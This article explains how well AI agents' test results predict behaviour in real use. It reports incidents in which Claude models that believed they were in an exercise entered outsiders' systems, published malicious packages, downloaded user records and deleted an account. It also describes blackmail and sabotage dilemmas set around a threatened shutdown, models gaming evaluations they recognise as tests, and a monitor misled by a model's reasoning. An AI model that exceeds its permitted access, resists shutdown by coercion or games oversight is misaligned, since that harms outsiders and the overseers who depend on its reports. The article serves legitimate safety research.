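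Checkability does not explain the whole pattern, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. A program can test code far more easily than judge a written update, yet the agents did better at communication. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder, and people may be more forgiving when they judge a message than when they run a program.

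The evidence therefore suggests that the models' skills transfer a good deal, but that test scores exaggerate how well the models do in ordinary work. It is harder to tell how this gap will change. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A person has to spend time judging each result, and people disagree even about finished work. The maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had already accepted.

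## AI agents in staged tests: whether behaviour there predicts behaviour in use

Developers use staged scenarios to test whether an AI agent would do something harmful, such as attack a company, because a real test could cause that harm. They give the agent imitation emails, files and tools, and record what it does. Such a test is a simulation, much like the ones robots practise in, and a developer who relies on the result assumes that the agent would act the same way in a real situation.

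That assumption can fail because the staged situation differs from use. A test may last twenty minutes when real work lasts days, or offer one obvious temptation when real work offers a hundred dull ones. It can also fail because the agent acts on a belief that it is being tested. ("Belief" here is shorthand for what a model states, or what its actions imply.) If $q$ is the share of runs in which the agent concludes that the situation is staged, the share of runs in which it does harm is

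$$h = q\,h_{\text{staged}} + (1-q)\,h_{\text{real}}$$

where $h_{\text{staged}}$ is the rate of harm when it has reached that conclusion and $h_{\text{real}}$ is the rate when it has not. Suppose an agent concludes that 40% of its test runs are staged, and does harm in 30% of those and 5% of the others. The test reports 15%. In real use it might think the situation staged only 2% of the time, and the rate would be 5.5%, so the test exaggerates the danger. An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test would produce the opposite error. With harm in only 1% of the runs it thinks staged, the test reports 3.4% and real use brings 4.9%.

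Making the test more realistic lowers $q$ in the test but doesn't correct $h_{\text{real}}$, which can still be wrong if the test covers the wrong situations. In the real world, $q$ is not always close to zero, because an agent can mistake real systems for staged ones.

### Real systems taken for an exercise

Several Claude models made that mistake in 2026 during security exercises that required them to find hidden information on a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the internet open, and the models entered outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four such incidents, which cover seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

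| Model | How it described its surroundings | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | Entered one outsider's systems and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
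| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Entered an outsider's system and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. It wrote that a website's defences against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing its package there would be a real attack and not acceptable. One step later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

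Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. Not all of this difference is bias, because the model in the incident had a fair reason to doubt that the system was real: it had been told there was no internet access, and the copies had not seen that instruction.

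Experiments with edited transcripts are harder to dismiss. The researchers restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the system was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route in every replay only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when it was the latest message, but 40% of the time after three more turns.

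The research model took more care, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, but it reached the wrong answer and did so again in 75% of replays. It stopped after recognising a company's name. That may have been luck, because it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up, eight times in all, but the command for doing so didn't work.

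Opus 4.7 is a different case because it took the target to be real. Asked during replays whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it also said that it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it always answered that nobody had. Adding a record of the company's years in business barely changed how often it touched the system (69% before, 67% after). A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to 23%, nearly all of it reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Making the test more realistic would not have changed this model's behaviour, but stating more clearly what it was allowed to touch probably would have.

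### Why Anthropic called the conduct misaligned

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. By September it had decided that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements about them.

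Anthropic's revised judgement rests on two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and a reckless model is willing to keep pursuing its task even when this could do harm. Neither fault requires concealment, and Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. Its tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but those tools can produce false results, and Anthropic treats the hints as inconclusive.

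It was somewhat unfair of the operators to blame the models for their first few steps, which relied on false information the operators had given them. This objection is much weaker for the later steps, when Mythos 5 was searching for cryptocurrency. Few security exercises would ask for that, and a human tester in that position would probably have telephoned the client.

Models may learn to assume that a situation is simulated during training, where many of the environments are simulated and the assumption is usually correct. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that the website or program was fake. A robot that learns to rely on a simulator's friction has a similar problem when it handles a real cup. Anthropic did not find a definite cause, though, and the habit became less common as training went on. It did find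 that biased reasoning decreased after extra training on tasks that have a legitimate obstacle and reward only accepting failure. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake.

### Staging the incidents again

None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which an AI auditor simulates the model's surroundings and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

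In every harmful run the model had called something about the situation fake, so for the two newer models the harm in this test came entirely from the first term of the formula, $q\,h_{\text{staged}}$. They judged the situation fake less often than Mythos 5, and when they did, they caused harm less often. Because the situation was in fact fake, the test cannot show what they would do on a real network that they had mistaken for an exercise. The formula also treats the belief as a cause of the behaviour, but in the Mythos 5 incident the model may have settled on "simulation" partly because that allowed it to continue.

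Results also vary between staged tests of similar tendencies. In another set of tasks, a model could succeed only by probing or breaking out of its permitted workspace. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried it in 70%, although it had done serious harm in only 27% of runs of the first test.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a separate incident while comparing seven models over 122 runs on imitation networks. Its researchers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), models took 19 actions directed at real outsiders, and the researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

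### Training on the test and training on advice

Developers use staged tests to improve models as well as to judge them, so it matters whether the improvement carries over to situations outside the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a well-known set of fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that it will soon be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. The test records whether the agent blackmails him. In two others, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

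Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across the three dilemmas. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained the model on them. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. Finally, they built a quite different dataset, in which a human user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice.

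| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored nearly the same, but they differed on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test brought no improvement on the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Once developers train on cases resembling a test, a good score is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, trained the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved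 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, as the last step in preparing the data. Without that step, the harmful rate was 19%. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. Few if any of these texts resembled the test, but the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

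Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault arose because almost all of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of conversations without tools. When the model acted as an agent, they think, it fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous machines. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct depended on the name.

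The audits are staged too, so the experiment shows transfer from one simulation to others. Evidence from use is less encouraging. Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, which should include the Opus 4.7 that attacked a real company. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's summary of experience, not a measurement, but it fits the dilemma results. The advice data look like a valuable exception that took many attempts to find.

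### How often models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure whether a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The website AI Productivity reports that GPT-5 identified standard tests as tests about 10% of the time and GPT-5.1 about 4%, with lower rates in tests built from real use. These figures are second-hand and best treated as rough.

OpenAI has studied a broader behaviour it calls *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during some of the training meant to improve their abilities, and it appeared in safety tests, ability tests and games. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment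 tests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often metagame respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since people behave better when someone is watching. OpenAI's experiments suggest that part of the reason is what a model thinks the test is for. A model that meets an obstacle in an obviously artificial task may decide that the examiner wants to know whether it can get past it, and so treat a warning sign as part of the puzzle. This is consistent with Anthropic's replicas, where all the serious harm came from models that had called the situation fake.

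Models that scored better on OpenAI's test tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them even though its rates were wrong. Similarly, the robot simulator ranked five control systems correctly but overstated their success.

Counts of written remarks about being tested miss the cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, and this problem is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A fall in the rate of such remarks from 10% to 4% could therefore mean that a model notices fewer tests, or only that it mentions fewer of them.

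### Checking staged tests against use

Staged tests are valuable in practice because they can reveal faults without harming anyone. The blackmail scenario revealed a fault in models from several companies and led Anthropic to change how it trains Claude. Researchers can also repeat a scenario thousands of times and change one detail, which they cannot do with a real incident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* makes a similar case for artificial settings in which researchers can measure both a failure and its remedy.

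Scenarios chosen to expose a fault are a poor guide to how often the fault will occur, and some of their designers never meant them to predict that. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers".

Even perfectly realistic tests can miss rare failures. If an agent does harm in a share $p$ of its tasks, the chance that it does none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without harm, a developer can be fairly confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000, and an agent that handled 100,000 tasks a day could still do harm 100 times a day. OpenAI now gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for such failures by changing the task after each attempt. The auditors have found models using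 other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that worked on its own for long periods and, in limited use inside the company, failed in ways that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and found that models which improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use. The new tests predicted behaviour, probably because they copied situations that had already occurred in real work. They give less assurance about failures that nobody has seen yet.

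The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should rely mainly on gradual release and live monitoring. It bases this on Claude Mythos Preview, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review. Under this approach, the agent's first serious mistake may harm someone. Safeguards that block an action reduce this risk, but they also prevent developers from seeing what the agent would have done next.

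OpenAI tries to combine the two approaches by having a new model continue real conversations, with personal details removed, while another model simulates the tools' responses. This makes the tasks as varied as real ones, but the new model can still detect that it is being tested if the simulated responses are inconsistent.

Searches of these records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The company also ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.
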